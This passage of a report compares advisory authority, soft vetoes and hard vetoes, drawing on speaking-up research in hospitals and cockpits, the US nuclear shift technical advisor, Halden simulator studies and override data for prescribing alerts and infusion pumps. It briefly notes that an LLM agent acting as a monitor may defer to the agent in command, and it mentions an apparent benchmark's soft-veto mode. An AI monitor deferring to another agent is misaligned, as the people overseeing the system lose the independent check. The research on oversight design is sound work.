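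One resident compared a direct challenge to "swearing at your parents". Participants also worried that the patient, who was awake, might lose trust in a team that argued in front of her. Operating-theatre staff can also fall silent, even though their patients are usually unconscious. Taylor and colleagues recall the death of Elaine Bromiley, after a British team could not secure her airway during anaesthesia. An inquiry found that several people in the room knew she urgently needed a surgical airway, but their low status kept them from saying so directly.

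### How many would speak up?

Two widely quoted figures suggest that trainees' willingness to speak up depends on the kind of problem. *Conflict in intensive care units* (Jabaley, Brummell and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on disagreements in hospitals, reports that 71 percent of trainees would raise a safety threat with an attending, the senior doctor in charge of a patient's care, but only 20 percent would raise unprofessional behaviour.

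The figures come from a survey by Martinez, Lehmann and colleagues (2017), *Speaking up about traditional and professionalism-related patient safety threats*. Of the 1,800 interns and residents invited from six US academic medical centres, 47 percent took part. They read two invented cases and said how likely they would be to speak up. The 71 and 20 percent refer only to the 251 respondents who thought the potential for harm was high (179 and 49 people respectively). The 2026 review leaves out this condition.

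Willingness was lower among respondents as a whole. According to *To err is human. To speak up?*, an American Medical Association article about the same survey, about six in ten would raise the safety threat with an attending and 9 percent would raise the unprofessional behaviour. About nine in ten would raise the same safety threat with a nurse, intern or resident. This gap of about 30 percentage points measures the gradient's effect on speaking up fairly directly, because only the rank of the person making the error changed.

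In the same survey, 291 (also 71 percent) of the 410 respondents who had observed a traditional safety threat at work said they had spoken up about it. This figure is based on what people remembered doing, and the earlier 71 percent on what they expected to do. Neither comes from direct observation, and the scarcity of direct challenges in Taylor and colleagues' simulation suggests that people may overestimate their own boldness.

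Other surveys found less silence, or a different kind. A quarter of the Swiss psychiatric staff had withheld a specific safety concern in the previous four weeks, although only 23 percent of those invited had responded. Among 771 trainees with clinical experience in Colombia, Mexico and Spain, *Speaking Up About Patient Safety, Withholding Voice and Safety Climate* found that more than a third had stayed silent in a risky situation, while 68.9 percent had prevented a colleague's error within the previous month. In *Saudi radiology trainees' insights on safety and professionalism in the workplace*, 58.1 percent of the trainees disagreed that raising safety concerns was difficult. An organisation should therefore measure silence in its own teams before assuming that juniors are too frightened to speak.

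### Graded challenges

Airlines and hospitals have tried to make objecting easier by giving juniors a script. In a graded challenge, the junior starts politely and becomes more forceful each time the senior fails to respond. One version goes by the name PACE, for probe, alert, challenge and emergency. The adviser in the reactor example might use it like this:

- Probe: ask why the pressure is falling while the water level rises.
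- Alert: warn that the core may be losing water through a leak.
- Challenge: say that cutting injection could uncover the core, and ask the supervisor to keep the pumps running until someone has checked the valves.
- Emergency: tell the supervisor to stop and call in someone with the authority to intervene.

With the script, a junior doesn't have to invent a tactful sentence under pressure or decide whether raising the matter again would be rude. A senior who has had the same training recognises the third sentence as an objection.

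Under the two-challenge rule in aviation, if the pilot flying does not respond adequately to two challenges, the other pilot assumes that he or she is incapacitated and takes control. This gives a junior pilot more than a veto, because the junior can replace the senior at the controls. Hospitals commonly use a milder form, in which staff state a concern at least twice and then take it to someone more senior. This works like a soft veto only if the doctor waits for an answer. If the operation continues while a nurse looks for the head of department, the nurse still has only advisory authority.

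The cockpit rule works less well when the captain is alert, confident and wrong. Such a captain will answer both challenges, so the first officer has to judge whether the answers are adequate, and the authority gradient again influences that judgment. Airlines can avoid this by requiring a fixed action in response to a particular call, as some do when either pilot calls for a go-around.

### What training has achieved

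Trials of speaking-up training have produced mixed results. Jabaley and colleagues conclude that the ability to challenge a superior seems trainable, citing a randomised trial by Friedman and colleagues (2017). Fifty residents received either lessons on challenging a superior or general instruction in managing a crisis. Two weeks later, each faced a simulated airway emergency in which a senior doctor made clearly wrong decisions. Raters who did not know who had received which training scored the quality of the residents' challenges. The median score was 5.0 for those taught to challenge a superior and 3.5 for the others.

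Raemer and colleagues (2016) found no such benefit among 71 practising anaesthetists. Those who attended a workshop on speaking up before a simulated operation did no better than those who attended it afterwards. The two trials differed in their participants and teaching, so comparing them does not show whether experienced staff are harder to train. Taylor and colleagues call script training largely unsuccessful, partly because it puts the burden on the junior and does not address the leader's part in making it safe to object.

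Broader team training covers much more than how to object. Jabaley and colleagues describe an intensive care programme with reported reductions in serious complications and mortality, and a large medical programme associated with lower surgical mortality. They also cite a controlled trial at several sites that found no effect on clinicians' behaviour or patients' outcomes. Even where outcomes improved, researchers could not isolate the effect of speaking up because the programmes changed several things at once.

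In 1994 the NTSB suggested a more demanding simulator exercise, in which the pilot at the controls makes deliberate mistakes. In ordinary sessions the captain might fly well, leaving the first officer nothing to challenge. The board acknowledged that practising mistakes might give pilots bad habits that they carry into real flights. It also endorsed a warning from the US aviation regulator that crews' attitudes tend to slip back if an airline does not repeat the training. A hospital or power plant could also test its advisers with staged errors, provided that it discloses the deception promptly afterwards.

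Training senior operators may be at least as useful. On intensive care rounds, according to Jabaley and colleagues, how inclusively the attending behaves is the main predictor of whether team members feel safe to speak, and the members' profession makes no significant difference. But a team can flatten the authority gradient too far. A summary of *CAP 737*, the UK aviation regulator's human factors handbook, gives the example of Delta Air Lines Flight 1141, which crashed at Dallas Fort Worth in 1988. The cockpit had become so relaxed that the crew chatted about unrelated things at critical times. Rules against such conversation help to correct this without discouraging objections.

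### Do juniors have to be direct?

Taylor and colleagues question whether trainers should try to replace hints with blunt challenges. After discussing the simulation, both the obstetricians and their teams said they preferred indirect challenges in practice. A nurse who remarks that the baby's heart rate has been low for three minutes can break a doctor's tunnel vision without alarming the patient. Some obstetricians said they already read a nurse's preparations for surgery as advice to operate. In a team that knows these signals, a hint may get a quicker response than a confrontation, and it is far easier for the junior.

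Participants also said that a tired or distracted leader may miss hints, and one nurse recalled a team that never picked up on her questions. The simulation could not measure how often hints work, because the obstetricians were following instructions to make their mistakes. When they approved of hinting, the researchers had already pointed out the hints to them, which nobody does during a real emergency.

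The two approaches can work together. Graded challenges already allow a junior to begin with a hint if there is time and move to a plain objection if the hint has no effect. Leaders can also learn to treat an unexpected question as a possible warning and ask what prompted it. The danger is that a junior hints once and takes silence as a considered answer. Independent advisers should normally speak plainly, partly because an unclear warning is hard to log or judge afterwards.

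### Rank and the three levels of authority

Advisory authority works only if the junior speaks up and the senior gives way. A steep authority gradient makes both less likely, so advice works worst in the teams that most need it. A soft veto makes the junior harder to ignore, because the senior operator has to stop and record a reason. How much harder depends on who reads the record. If the operator's own manager reads it the same day, rank protects the operator less. If nobody reads it, or if the operator also writes the adviser's appraisal, the adviser may suffer for disagreeing.

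A hard veto can stop a senior operator who won't yield, but the adviser still has to object, and the veto doesn't directly raise the detection rate.

Suppose an adviser privately recognises 80 of 100 unsafe decisions. With a shallow gradient, the adviser objects to 72 of them, and the operator heeds three-quarters of those objections under advisory authority and seven-eighths under a soft veto. With a steep gradient, the adviser objects to only 40, and the operator heeds two-fifths and seven-tenths respectively. These invented figures give the following numbers of unsafe decisions stopped:

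| Level of authority | Shallow gradient | Steep gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory authority | 54 | 16 |
| Soft veto | 63 | 28 |
| Hard veto | 72 | 40 |

In the team with the steep gradient, a hard veto stops two and a half times as many unsafe decisions as advice does, but still fewer than advice alone stops in the other team. Where advisers already recognise most dangers, an organisation may gain more by getting them to speak up than by giving them more power.

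The calculation doesn't include any effect a veto might have in making the adviser bolder or more hesitant. The surveys and simulations covered people with only advisory authority, so they can't show which effect is more likely. An adviser has to invoke a veto explicitly, so it is least useful to people who only hint at their concerns. An LLM agent has no career to protect, but it may still defer to the agent in command.

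Organisations can also require the adviser's explicit consent before a decision goes ahead. A frightened adviser then can't let a decision through just by staying silent, though some will still approve things they believe are dangerous. The rule causes delays whenever the adviser is absent or busy, so it suits decisions that can safely wait.

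## What has an adviser without a veto achieved in nuclear control rooms?

Since 1980, US nuclear plants have had a safety adviser on duty, the shift technical advisor, who may only give advice. The advisor originally had no part in running the plant, unlike the first officers and trainee doctors who kept quiet in front of their seniors. The evidence about the post comes from interviews, arguments among regulators and a few small simulator experiments. Because it covers only advisers without a veto, it can show how useful their advice has been but not whether a veto would have worked better.

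### A post created after Three Mile Island

According to the NRC's *Draft Interim Staff Guidance Augmenting NUREG-1791* (2024), US rules before the Three Mile Island accident required little more than an operator at the controls and a senior operator on site or on call. They did not require an engineer. After the accident, the NRC told every plant to have a shift technical advisor on duty by 1 January 1980. The adviser needed a bachelor's degree or equivalent in science or engineering, but could not handle the controls or command the crew.

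In an emergency, according to Bley's *Perspective on an Independent Shift Technical Advisor*, the adviser watches how the operators respond as they work through their procedures and separately checks that the most important readings are moving in the expected direction.

The adviser brought engineering knowledge into the control room and gave the crew a second opinion from someone not busy operating the plant. A supervisor with an engineering degree could supply only the knowledge, and much of the later argument was about whether the second opinion mattered.

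### What crews said in 1984

NUREG/CR-3396, a 1984 contractor's report for the NRC, drew on interviews with 47 people at nine plants. It found few cases in which an adviser had helped significantly during a transient, a disturbance that disrupts the reactor's steady operation. Crews were also reluctant to use inexperienced advisers.

A small number of successes is hard to interpret without knowing how many chances the advisers had. Crews handle most transients correctly, and an adviser can help only with those the crew is getting wrong. The post was also only about four years old. Interviewees may have forgotten small contributions, such as a question that made an operator recheck a gauge.

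Crews were reluctant to consult some advisers because they did not trust them, which suggests that the main problem arose before an adviser could object to anything. If the main problem had been a lack of power, one would expect accounts of advisers who saw a danger, objected and lost the argument. Even Jesse Ebersole, who wanted to keep the adviser separate from the operators, conceded in 1984 that some "new, green" advisers met the requirements on paper but might do more harm than good in the control room.

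Advisers' lack of power may have made their inexperience worse. A supervisor who doesn't have to answer an adviser has little reason to involve one, and an adviser who is seldom involved learns slowly. The NRC's *Policy Statement on Engineering Expertise on Shift* (1986), a letter to plant owners, encouraged plants with separate advisers to give them a more active part in the shift, which could be done without a veto. The advisers would rotate with a crew, review the plant's logs, attend handovers and training, and keep track of the plant's condition.

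The invented example from the expected-loss model shows how an adviser's experience can reduce losses more than a veto does. If the adviser in that example counts as experienced, the expected loss with advisory authority is 13.1 units when each needless stop adds a loss of 10 units. An inexperienced adviser might object to 30 percent of unsafe decisions instead of 70, and to 10 percent of safe ones instead of 5. If the crew heeded a fifth of this adviser's correct objections and a tenth of the mistaken ones, the expected loss would be 18.9, only slightly below the 20 units with no adviser. A hard veto would reduce it to 15.0, which is still worse than the experienced adviser's result without a veto. To match that result, the inexperienced adviser with a veto would have to detect about 39 percent of unsafe decisions.

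If a needless stop counts as a loss of 500 units, giving the inexperienced adviser a hard veto raises the overall loss to 63. A plant that doubted its advisers' judgement therefore had good reason to train them before giving them more power. The interviews do not show how an experienced adviser with a veto would have performed, because no plant studied had such an adviser.

The NRC's commissioners later viewed the post more favorably. In a 1989 policy statement, which Bley quotes, they called the adviser "a worthwhile addition to the operating staff" and supported keeping the position.

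### Should the supervisor be the adviser?

Several experts thought that plants should give the engineering knowledge to someone who could act on it. ACRS (1984), a committee that advises the NRC on reactor safety, supported letting plants combine the adviser's job with a licensed senior operator's. This person would need the qualifications for both jobs and could be the shift supervisor or the supervisor's assistant. The committee expected better qualifications to bring higher pay and status, which would attract better people. It wanted plants to make the change gradually so that they did not lose experienced operators. In an earlier letter, the committee had endorsed combining the jobs while acknowledging that this moved away from having an adviser independent of the operating staff.

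David Ward, the committee's acting chairman, wanted the separate post to disappear eventually. He thought it better for the supervisor to have both engineering ability and authority than for another engineer to act as a "back-seat driver" in an emergency. He preferred to get detailed technical help from an on-site engineering group that was always on call. Another member, Harold Lewis, also favoured combining the jobs, and complained that the committee had said so in 1982 and was now avoiding the subject.

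Ward's objection is strongest when time is short. Only the supervisor can give the order, so every minute spent debating with the adviser delays it. But the adviser may be the only person with time to notice that the crew has misread the situation. Bley, who served in the US nuclear navy, recalls many emergencies that crews ended with the help of a hint from senior officers who were watching. When those officers took over instead, the response often went badly. His recollections support the view that advising works better than taking command, although naval officers have a standing that a new graduate in a control room does not.

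Ebersole opposed combining the jobs even if senior operators had engineering training. He argued that a third person with a different perspective would have prevented the 1982 accident in which an Air Florida jet hit Washington's 14th Street Bridge. NRC staff checked this with the investigator in charge, who told them that the investigation had concluded the opposite (NRC, 1984). The staff also cited a presidential task force's 1981 finding that a third crew member was not justified on safety grounds.

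The aircraft example is weak evidence for either side. The Air Florida first officer had already questioned the engine readings during the take-off run, and the captain continued. A third person might have persuaded him, or he might have dismissed them too. The DC-8 that ran out of fuel near Portland had a third crew member, a flight engineer, and the captain still did not respond in time. But a flight engineer has systems to run, and the original shift technical advisor had none, so findings about a third crew member are weak evidence about an adviser who only watches.

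The NRC staff conceded Ebersole's main point, that a person doing both jobs would find it harder to keep a "diverse" perspective. But they thought the combination of operating experience and engineering knowledge, along with greater acceptance by the crew, made up for this. The NRC allowed plants to combine the jobs from October 1985. In its letter the following February, it encouraged them to do so, with the eventual goal of having the shift supervisor hold both.

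A supervisor who holds both jobs has far more power than any adviser, but the team no longer has a separate adviser. In the invented example, replacing an experienced adviser with a better-educated supervisor is worthwhile only if the share of unsafe decisions falls from 2 percent to about 1.3 percent. An engineering education might reduce it that much, but neither side of the dispute offered a measurement. If the assistant supervisor holds both jobs, a second qualified person remains in the room, but that person has operating duties and works for the supervisor whose decisions need checking.

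### Where the adviser sits

Researchers at the Halden Reactor Project in Norway, who test crews in a full control-room simulator, later studied whether a separate adviser keeps an independent view. In an early study from 2000, the adviser's location seemed to affect how well he spotted problems in what the operators were doing.

A 2013 study with Swedish operators gave a similar hint. Bye (2020) reports in *Experiments performed in Halden simulators, the link between technology and crew roles* that an adviser helped in some circumstances but did not improve the crews' performance in general. He suggests this was because the adviser worked as another team member and took on tasks from the shift supervisor. The adviser had a better overview when watching the crew on video from another room without talking to them. The researchers had designed these studies to answer other questions, so the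 effect of location might have been an accident of the set-up.

They therefore ran an experiment on location itself, which Kaarstad, Nystad and colleagues reported in HWR-1298 (2020). Five crews of licensed operators, who normally worked together at their home plant, each went through six complex scenarios. The adviser sat in one of three places:

- at the shift supervisor's desk
- at an adjacent desk with separate instrument displays
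- in another room with displays

In all three places, the adviser had information about the plant and could see and hear the crew.

Bley reports that the researchers observed groupthink when the adviser was in the control room, at either desk, but not when the adviser was in the other room. Groupthink is the tendency of a close group to overlook bad outcomes, become overconfident and resist new information. The adviser was also a better independent observer from the other room. In the control room, the supervisor often used the adviser as an extra operator. The crews preferred having the adviser there because the adviser could help them.

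A supervisor can easily hand a checklist to an adviser at the next desk, and an adviser who is reading a checklist is not watching the whole plant. The adviser in the control room may therefore have done worse because of social pressure, extra work or both. A follow-up study could keep the adviser in the control room but forbid the supervisor to assign the adviser tasks. If that adviser did as well as one in another room, plants could solve the problem with a rule instead of a separate room.

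The experiment was also small. Five crews and six scenarios make 30 runs, or ten for each location if the researchers divided them equally. Bley reports groupthink and the quality of the adviser's observation, but gives no count of unsafe decisions that the adviser caught or missed, so his account provides no detection rate for the expected-loss formula.

Another Halden study, described by Bye, points to the benefits of close teamwork. Crews diagnosed an accident in a standard version and a more complex one. Ratings of how well each crew thought together had almost no correlation with diagnosis time in the standard version (0.01). In the complex version the correlation was −0.60, so crews with better ratings tended to find the fault sooner. Operators need to talk to each other in a confusing emergency, but that is also when they are most likely to need someone who has stayed out of the conversation.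 Crews also want the adviser's help with their work, so a plant that moves its adviser to another room will probably need someone else to provide that help.

### "No harm followed"

The Halden result became part of an argument about NuScale, a US design in which operators run several small reactors from one control room. In 2021 the NRC's staff proposed that a NuScale plant could do without a shift technical advisor even if its senior operators had no engineering degree. They based this on the operators' training, which covers physics, thermodynamics and accident analysis, and on control-room displays and a plant design that make the reactors' condition easier to understand. A second senior operator would also be on shift.

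According to Bley, these arguments dealt well with education and workload but did not address independent observation. When the advisory committee raised the Halden experiment, the staff dismissed its importance because the groupthink had led to no bad consequences. Bley replied that this was luck. He compared the staff's reasoning with the reasoning that preceded the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke up in 1986 after a rubber seal called an O-ring leaked. Managers and engineers had seen partly eroded O-rings after earlier flights and taken the lack of complete failure as proof of a safety margin. The physicist Richard Feynman objected that the seals had already failed to meet their design requirements.

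The comparison works reasonably well for judging how the adviser did the job. The NRC had created the post partly to get an independent view, and the adviser was not providing one in the control room, whether or not a simulated reactor was damaged. The comparison works less well for showing that groupthink causes accidents, because a crew can agree too readily and still be right.

Thirty runs were too few to settle the question in any case. If 20 of them had the adviser in the control room and none ended badly, the true rate of bad endings could still be as high as about 14 percent, with 95 percent confidence. Even that limit holds only if the runs were independent, and the same five crews carried out all of them. The staff could reasonably have said that the experiment did not show harm, but not that it showed the harm to be small.

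Bley nevertheless agreed that NuScale could drop the post, because the operators can simply shut down a module that becomes confusing or takes too much attention and concentrate on the others. Passive cooling then carries heat away from the module without the crew having to manage it. An independent observer is most valuable when a crew is absorbed in a confusing problem, and the NuScale crew can get rid of the problem without first understanding it.

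He limited his agreement to NuScale's systems and practices, and warned against assuming that other plants could do the same. An operator of an older reactor may have to work out what is wrong before choosing a safe action, as the crew at Three Mile Island had to. Outside nuclear power too, a team needs its adviser less if it has one action that is safe in almost any situation and has practised using it early.

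### Do two monitors catch more than one?

People may pay less attention when they know that someone else is watching too. Psychologists call this reduced effort in groups social loafing. It could weaken the case for an independent observer, which depends on a second person catching mistakes the first one misses.

| Each person's detection rate when sharing the task | Rate at which at least one notices |
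|---|---|
| 80% | 96% |
| 60% | 84% |
| 55% | 80% |
| 50% | 75% |

In an invented example where two people's misses are independent, the second person adds nothing if sharing the task lowers each person's detection rate from 80 to 55 percent. If that rate falls to 50 percent, the pair does worse than one person alone.

In *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), Skitka and colleagues gave two-person crews and people working alone a simulated flight task with an automated aid that was sometimes wrong. The crews were as likely as the individuals to miss events that the aid failed to signal, and as likely to follow the aid when it contradicted the other instruments. Training about the danger of trusting automation reduced how often people wrongly followed the aid, but not how often they missed events.

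Cymek (2018) looked more directly at effort in *Redundant Automation Monitoring*. People who shared the task of checking an automated system with a partner checked it less than people who worked alone.

Both experiments gave two people much the same task. In a control room, by contrast, the operators follow procedures while the shift technical advisor watches the overall state of the plant. This division should reduce loafing, since neither person can assume that the other is doing the same work. The advantage shrinks if the supervisor uses the adviser as another operator, as happened at Halden. Operators may also relax because an adviser is present, but none of these experiments measured that in a control room.

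Another study that Bye describes suggests that work rules can keep people checking. Participants used a computerised procedure that marked each condition as met or not met, and the researchers made some of the marks wrong. In a training centre, people without operating licences noticed when the computer wrongly reported that a condition was not met, but not when it wrongly reported that one was met. A wrong "not met" interrupts the work, which gives people a reason to look again. In a follow-up at a nuclear plant's training simulator, the crew did not have this problem because they checked everything, as their plant's rules required and as they had been trained to do.

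The plant crew may also have done better because they knew the equipment, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the rule. Bye also raises workload as a concern, since a crew that checks everything has less time for other tasks. Still, a plant has good reason to give the adviser a specific list of readings to confirm from the original instruments, because asking two people to monitor things in general encourages each to rely on the other.

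### Kinds of independence

An adviser can be separate from the senior operator in some ways and not in others. The shift technical advisor post has involved at least four kinds of separation: in information, location, reporting line and incentives.

Independent information means that the adviser can learn something the crew doesn't know or has misunderstood. Bley's account of a 2010 fire at the H. B. Robinson plant in South Carolina shows that training matters as much as instruments. The operators did not recognise that the reactor was cooling too fast. They attributed this to their simulator training, in which similar events had often led to emergency water injection. The training department had also given out wrong information about the effect of resetting a certain relay. An adviser who had taken the same courses could have held the same mistaken beliefs, even while sitting in another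 room and reporting to another manager.

Bley argues that a fresh view can help in serious events because they tend to involve surprises, misleading readings and several failures at once. He does not claim that an independent observer would have rescued the crew at Robinson. He also recalls that a newcomer who walks into a control room sometimes asks the question that makes a crew reconsider. The newcomer may see the same instruments as the crew but has not spent the past 20 minutes committed to one explanation.

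The Halden experiment suggests that putting the adviser in a separate room protects that fresh view during the event. But the supervisor benefits from the adviser's better overview only once the adviser communicates it, and separation makes that slower. An adviser in another room may also miss a gesture or find it harder to interrupt.

A separate reporting line means that the supervisor cannot direct the adviser's work or write their appraisal. The plant that put its adviser under the shift engineer almost guaranteed that the adviser would become an extra operator when the crew was busy. An engineering department outside the operations staff could employ the adviser instead. The Halden experiment varied where the adviser sat but not who they reported to, so it does not show how much a separate reporting line would add.

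Advisers can have different incentives even when their formal reporting line is separate from the crew's. An adviser who hopes to become a senior operator may need the crew's good opinion and so may soften an objection, much as a trainee doctor would. Another might object too readily if managers reward the number of concerns raised. None of the studies of the post measured either effect.

Advisers can be more effective when they are less separate from the crew. DOE (1993) advised US nuclear facilities that the most effective dedicated advisers routinely work on shift with one crew, because they already know the plant's condition when an emergency begins and the operators find them more credible. The point about credibility is consistent with the crews' reluctance in 1984 to use advisers they considered inexperienced. However, DOE's advice seems to conflict with Halden's advice to keep the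 adviser apart.

The two can be reconciled if the adviser works with the crew on ordinary days and moves to a separate room when a transient begins. The crew would know the adviser, and the adviser would already be informed, but the supervisor could not easily give the adviser tasks during the emergency. Months of working together might still make the adviser think like the crew, so a simulator trial should compare advisers who know the crew with equally experienced ones who do not.

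### An engineer on call

According to Bley, every US nuclear plant still had a shift technical advisor in each crew in 2021, although at some plants the advisor could also be the senior operator. The NRC has been preparing licensing rules for new reactors, called Part 53, under which a company would propose its own minimum staff and support the proposal with analyses and tests instead of following fixed staffing numbers.

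The NRC's draft staffing guidance of October 2024 required these plants to make engineering expertise available to the people on shift, but it did not require a shift technical advisor. The company would have to explain where the engineer would be, how quickly they would respond, what plant information they could see, and how they and the crew would communicate. Both the draft and the rules could still change.

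This is close to Ward's 1984 proposal, and it could work well for a crew that knows it needs help. A specialist on call may know more than any engineer a plant could afford to keep on every shift. But a crew that has misunderstood the plant may not see a need to call. At Three Mile Island, for example, the operators wrongly thought they knew why the water level was high.

An off-site engineer could also be more independent than an adviser sitting beside the supervisor. With live readings and sound from the control room, the engineer would be in much the same position as the adviser in Halden's separate room. The important difference is whether the engineer is already watching or waits to be called. A company could require the crew to connect the engineer at the start of every transient, whether or not the supervisor wants advice.

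## What happens when the senior operator can override an objection?

A shift technical advisor who cannot persuade the supervisor has no further power. A soft veto, which the supervisor could override, would add a stop that gives the supervisor a reason to reconsider the decision. It would also create a record that lets other people see the override.

An objection that interrupts the senior operator helps only if the operator reads it. If most objections turn out to be wrong, the operator learns to dismiss them unread. Recording the reason for each override takes longer to have an effect. Operators who expect a colleague to read their reasons may think harder before writing them, and a manager who reads many of them may spot an operator who overrides too freely or an adviser who objects too often. The record has neither effect if operators can pick a stock phrase or if nobody reads the log.

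### Alerts in prescribing software

Hospital prescribing software has produced far more data on overrides than any human adviser. When a doctor orders a drug, the software checks the order against information such as the patient's allergies, other medicines and kidney function. If it finds a conflict, it interrupts the order with a warning. The doctor can change the prescription, cancel it, or override the warning, usually after choosing a reason from a menu.

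An alert has no rank, it can't answer questions or press its point, and a doctor can dismiss it without risking embarrassment. Override rates for alerts therefore don't predict how often a supervisor would override a respected engineer. They also provide no evidence about advisers who keep quiet, since the software issues every warning its rules call for. The effects of frequent false objections and routine paperwork probably carry over better, because they depend on the person who receives the objection.

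### How often do doctors override alerts?

*Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* reports that prescribers at two Saudi hospitals overrode 95 percent of about 4.4 million alerts from 5.1 million prescribed medicines. On the wards, there were 323 alerts for every 100 medicines ordered. Reviewers checked 307 alerts and most often faulted overrides of drug-allergy warnings. Those overrides can expose patients to reactions ranging from hives to anaphylactic shock.

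The cry-wolf effect applies here too. Repeated false alerts can make overriding a habit, according to *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*. Some false alerts are software faults. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes an alert that hospitals had intended for staff admitting a patient, but that appeared whenever an outpatient clinician opened the patient's record, where it was not useful however careful the clinician was.

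Other hospitals have much lower override rates. In a sample of 46,212 alerts from Saudi Arabia, *The Reasons for Physicians and Pharmacists’ Acceptance of Clinical Support Systems* found that doctors overrode 22 percent in the emergency room, 26 percent on the wards and 29 percent in outpatient clinics. It compares these figures with rates of 49 to 96 percent in other studies.

More selective alerts may reduce overrides. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* examined warnings about a common group of painkillers, shown only for patients whose genes slow the breakdown of these drugs. Doctors overrode 882 of 2,361 alerts, or 37 percent. The yearly rate was 40 percent in 2020, 34 percent in 2022 and 40 percent in 2024, so it did not rise steadily over the five years.

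The doctors in that study also seem to have distinguished between patients. They overrode 39 percent of alerts for patients with intermediate drug breakdown and 30 percent for those with the poorest breakdown. Previous use of such a painkiller made a much larger difference. Doctors overrode 60 percent of alerts for patients who had taken one before and 4 percent (37 of 949) for the rest. Earlier use without trouble is a sensible reason to doubt a warning, though it does not prove that another course will be safe.

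### When a high override rate is correct

An override rate is hard to interpret without checking whether the alerts were right. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined drug interaction warnings in primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals. Between 2009 and 2011, clinicians accepted 40 percent of 24,849 alerts and overrode the rest. The researchers reviewed eight randomly chosen overrides from each of the 62 clinicians with the highest override rates, and judged 338 of the 496 to be appropriate.

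If that sample represented all the overrides, 100 alerts would divide up like this:

- Clinicians accepted 40.
- They appropriately overrode 41.
- They inappropriately overrode 19.

A clinician who never made a mistake would still have overridden at least 41 of the 100 alerts, and more if some of the accepted alerts were also wrong. If ten of those were wrong, the clinician would have overridden 51, not far below the actual 60. If the alerts were less selective and 90 percent were false, the same clinician would override 90 percent of them.

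The projection is rough because the sample came only from the heaviest overriders. The practices had also screened out many unimportant warnings beforehand, so their results may not apply to hospitals that have not. The 19 inappropriate overrides in the sample still exposed patients to risks such as sharp falls in blood pressure, heart damage and serotonin syndrome, a potentially dangerous drug reaction.

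Inappropriate overrides seem to be associated with more harm. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a review of earlier research, describes a study by Wong and colleagues that found 16.5 definite or potential drug injuries per 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.7 per 100 appropriate ones. Inappropriate overrides were also associated with about two more days in intensive care. Sicker patients may be harder to prescribe for and may stay longer, so the overrides may not have caused all of the difference.

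The gap in that study varied with the type of alert. For warnings about kidney function, the rates were 30.8 per 100 inappropriate overrides and zero per 100 appropriate ones. For dose warnings, they were 17.6 and 11.1. So a reviewer's judgment that an override was appropriate was much more reassuring for kidney warnings than for dose warnings. To learn which alerts need a stronger rule, a hospital should measure harm separately for each type.

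### What the stated reasons reveal

*An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) reports that doctors at a hospital in Medina overrode 6,551 of 7,098 interaction alerts in 2020. The most common reason was "Will Monitor as Recommended" (33 percent), followed by a promise to adjust the dose as recommended (27 percent).

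Both reasons describe what the doctor intends to do later. The log entry alone can't show whether the doctor did it, so a reader would have to look up the patient's later tests and doses. The promise to adjust the dose also makes the override rate hard to interpret, because a doctor who keeps that promise has largely followed the warning. In the records from the two Saudi hospitals, 37.7 percent of overrides had no recorded reason.

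A doctor who appears to accept an alert may still override it later. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses* counts a doctor as overriding an alert if the doctor cancels the prescription but reorders the drug for the same patient within 48 hours. Many doctors did this. A log that covered only the first response would record these alerts as accepted.

A useful reason for an override has to contain something that another person can check. In the reactor example, "pressuriser level high" only repeats the belief that led to the mistake. A better form would require the supervisor to enter the current pressure, explain why it is falling and give a time for checking again. That takes longer than choosing from a menu, so it suits an adviser who objects a few times a month better than software that objects 32 times in a morning. A manager could also read every reason if there were only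 a few a month.

### Dose limits on infusion pumps

An infusion pump feeds a drug into a patient's vein at a set rate, and many pumps check that rate against preset limits for each drug. As *Exploring the Current Landscape of Intravenous Infusion Practices and Errors (ECLIPSE)* explains, staff can confirm a dose beyond a soft limit and continue, but they cannot override a hard limit. According to *Benchmarking Drug Library Compliance and Alert Rates in Smart Infusion Pumps*, staff who reach a hard limit must reprogram the infusion or stop using the checking software.

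*Smart pumps improve medication safety but increase alert burden in neonatal care* analysed more than 370,000 infusion starts in a newborn intensive care unit between 2014 and 2016. Staff overrode 79 percent of the warnings at the soft upper limit. They also reprogrammed or cancelled 2,093 infusions after such warnings, so a warning that staff usually override can still change many decisions. The pump records don't show how many of these infusions would have harmed a baby.

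The hard limit stopped another 160 attempts, including some at 7 to 29 times the maximum dose. Combining the two limits lets staff give unusual doses while blocking extreme ones. Just 17 percent of infusions produced most of the alerts. The unit could probably have removed many false objections by reviewing the limits for a few drugs, without weakening the rest.

Pumps miss errors that don't involve an unusual dose. The *ECLIPSE* article describes an earlier hospital study by Husch and colleagues, who found 37 infusions running at the wrong rate and 14 delivering the wrong medicine. They estimated that a pump not connected to the hospital's other systems would have prevented only one of these errors. A rate can be within the limits for a drug and still differ from what the doctor ordered. Changing who may override the pump would not have helped with errors that triggered no alert.

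### Who should hold the override?

When the operator whose decision was blocked can override the objection, as with prescribing alerts and the soft-veto mode of NRT-Bench, the delay is short. Requiring a second person, such as another senior doctor or a shift supervisor, to approve the override takes longer, but that person did not propose the decision.

The Harvard figures can help illustrate what a second person might add. Suppose this person reviews all 60 overrides in every 100 alerts, stops three-quarters of the inappropriate ones and mistakenly stops a tenth of the appropriate ones. The table compares the result with the two extremes. Its second row uses these invented rates.

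| Who may override | Inappropriate overrides stopped, of 19 | Appropriate overrides stopped, of 41 |
|---|---|---|
| The prescriber | 0 | 0 |
| A second person | 14 | 4 |
| Nobody | 19 | 41 |

The second person would catch most of the dangerous prescriptions while blocking a tenth as much treatment. The benefit would be smaller if the second person were junior to the prescriber, because the authority gradient would affect this decision too. Reviewing the roughly 4.2 million overrides at the two Saudi hospitals would take 70,000 hours at one minute each. The hospital in Medina had only about 18 interaction overrides a day. A hospital with millions of overrides would have to remove most of its false alerts first or require a second person only for the most dangerous overrides.

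A second person from the same team may share the operator's deadline and manager. An organisation can avoid this by giving the power to override objections to a separate authority, as NASA has tried to do.

### NASA's technical authorities

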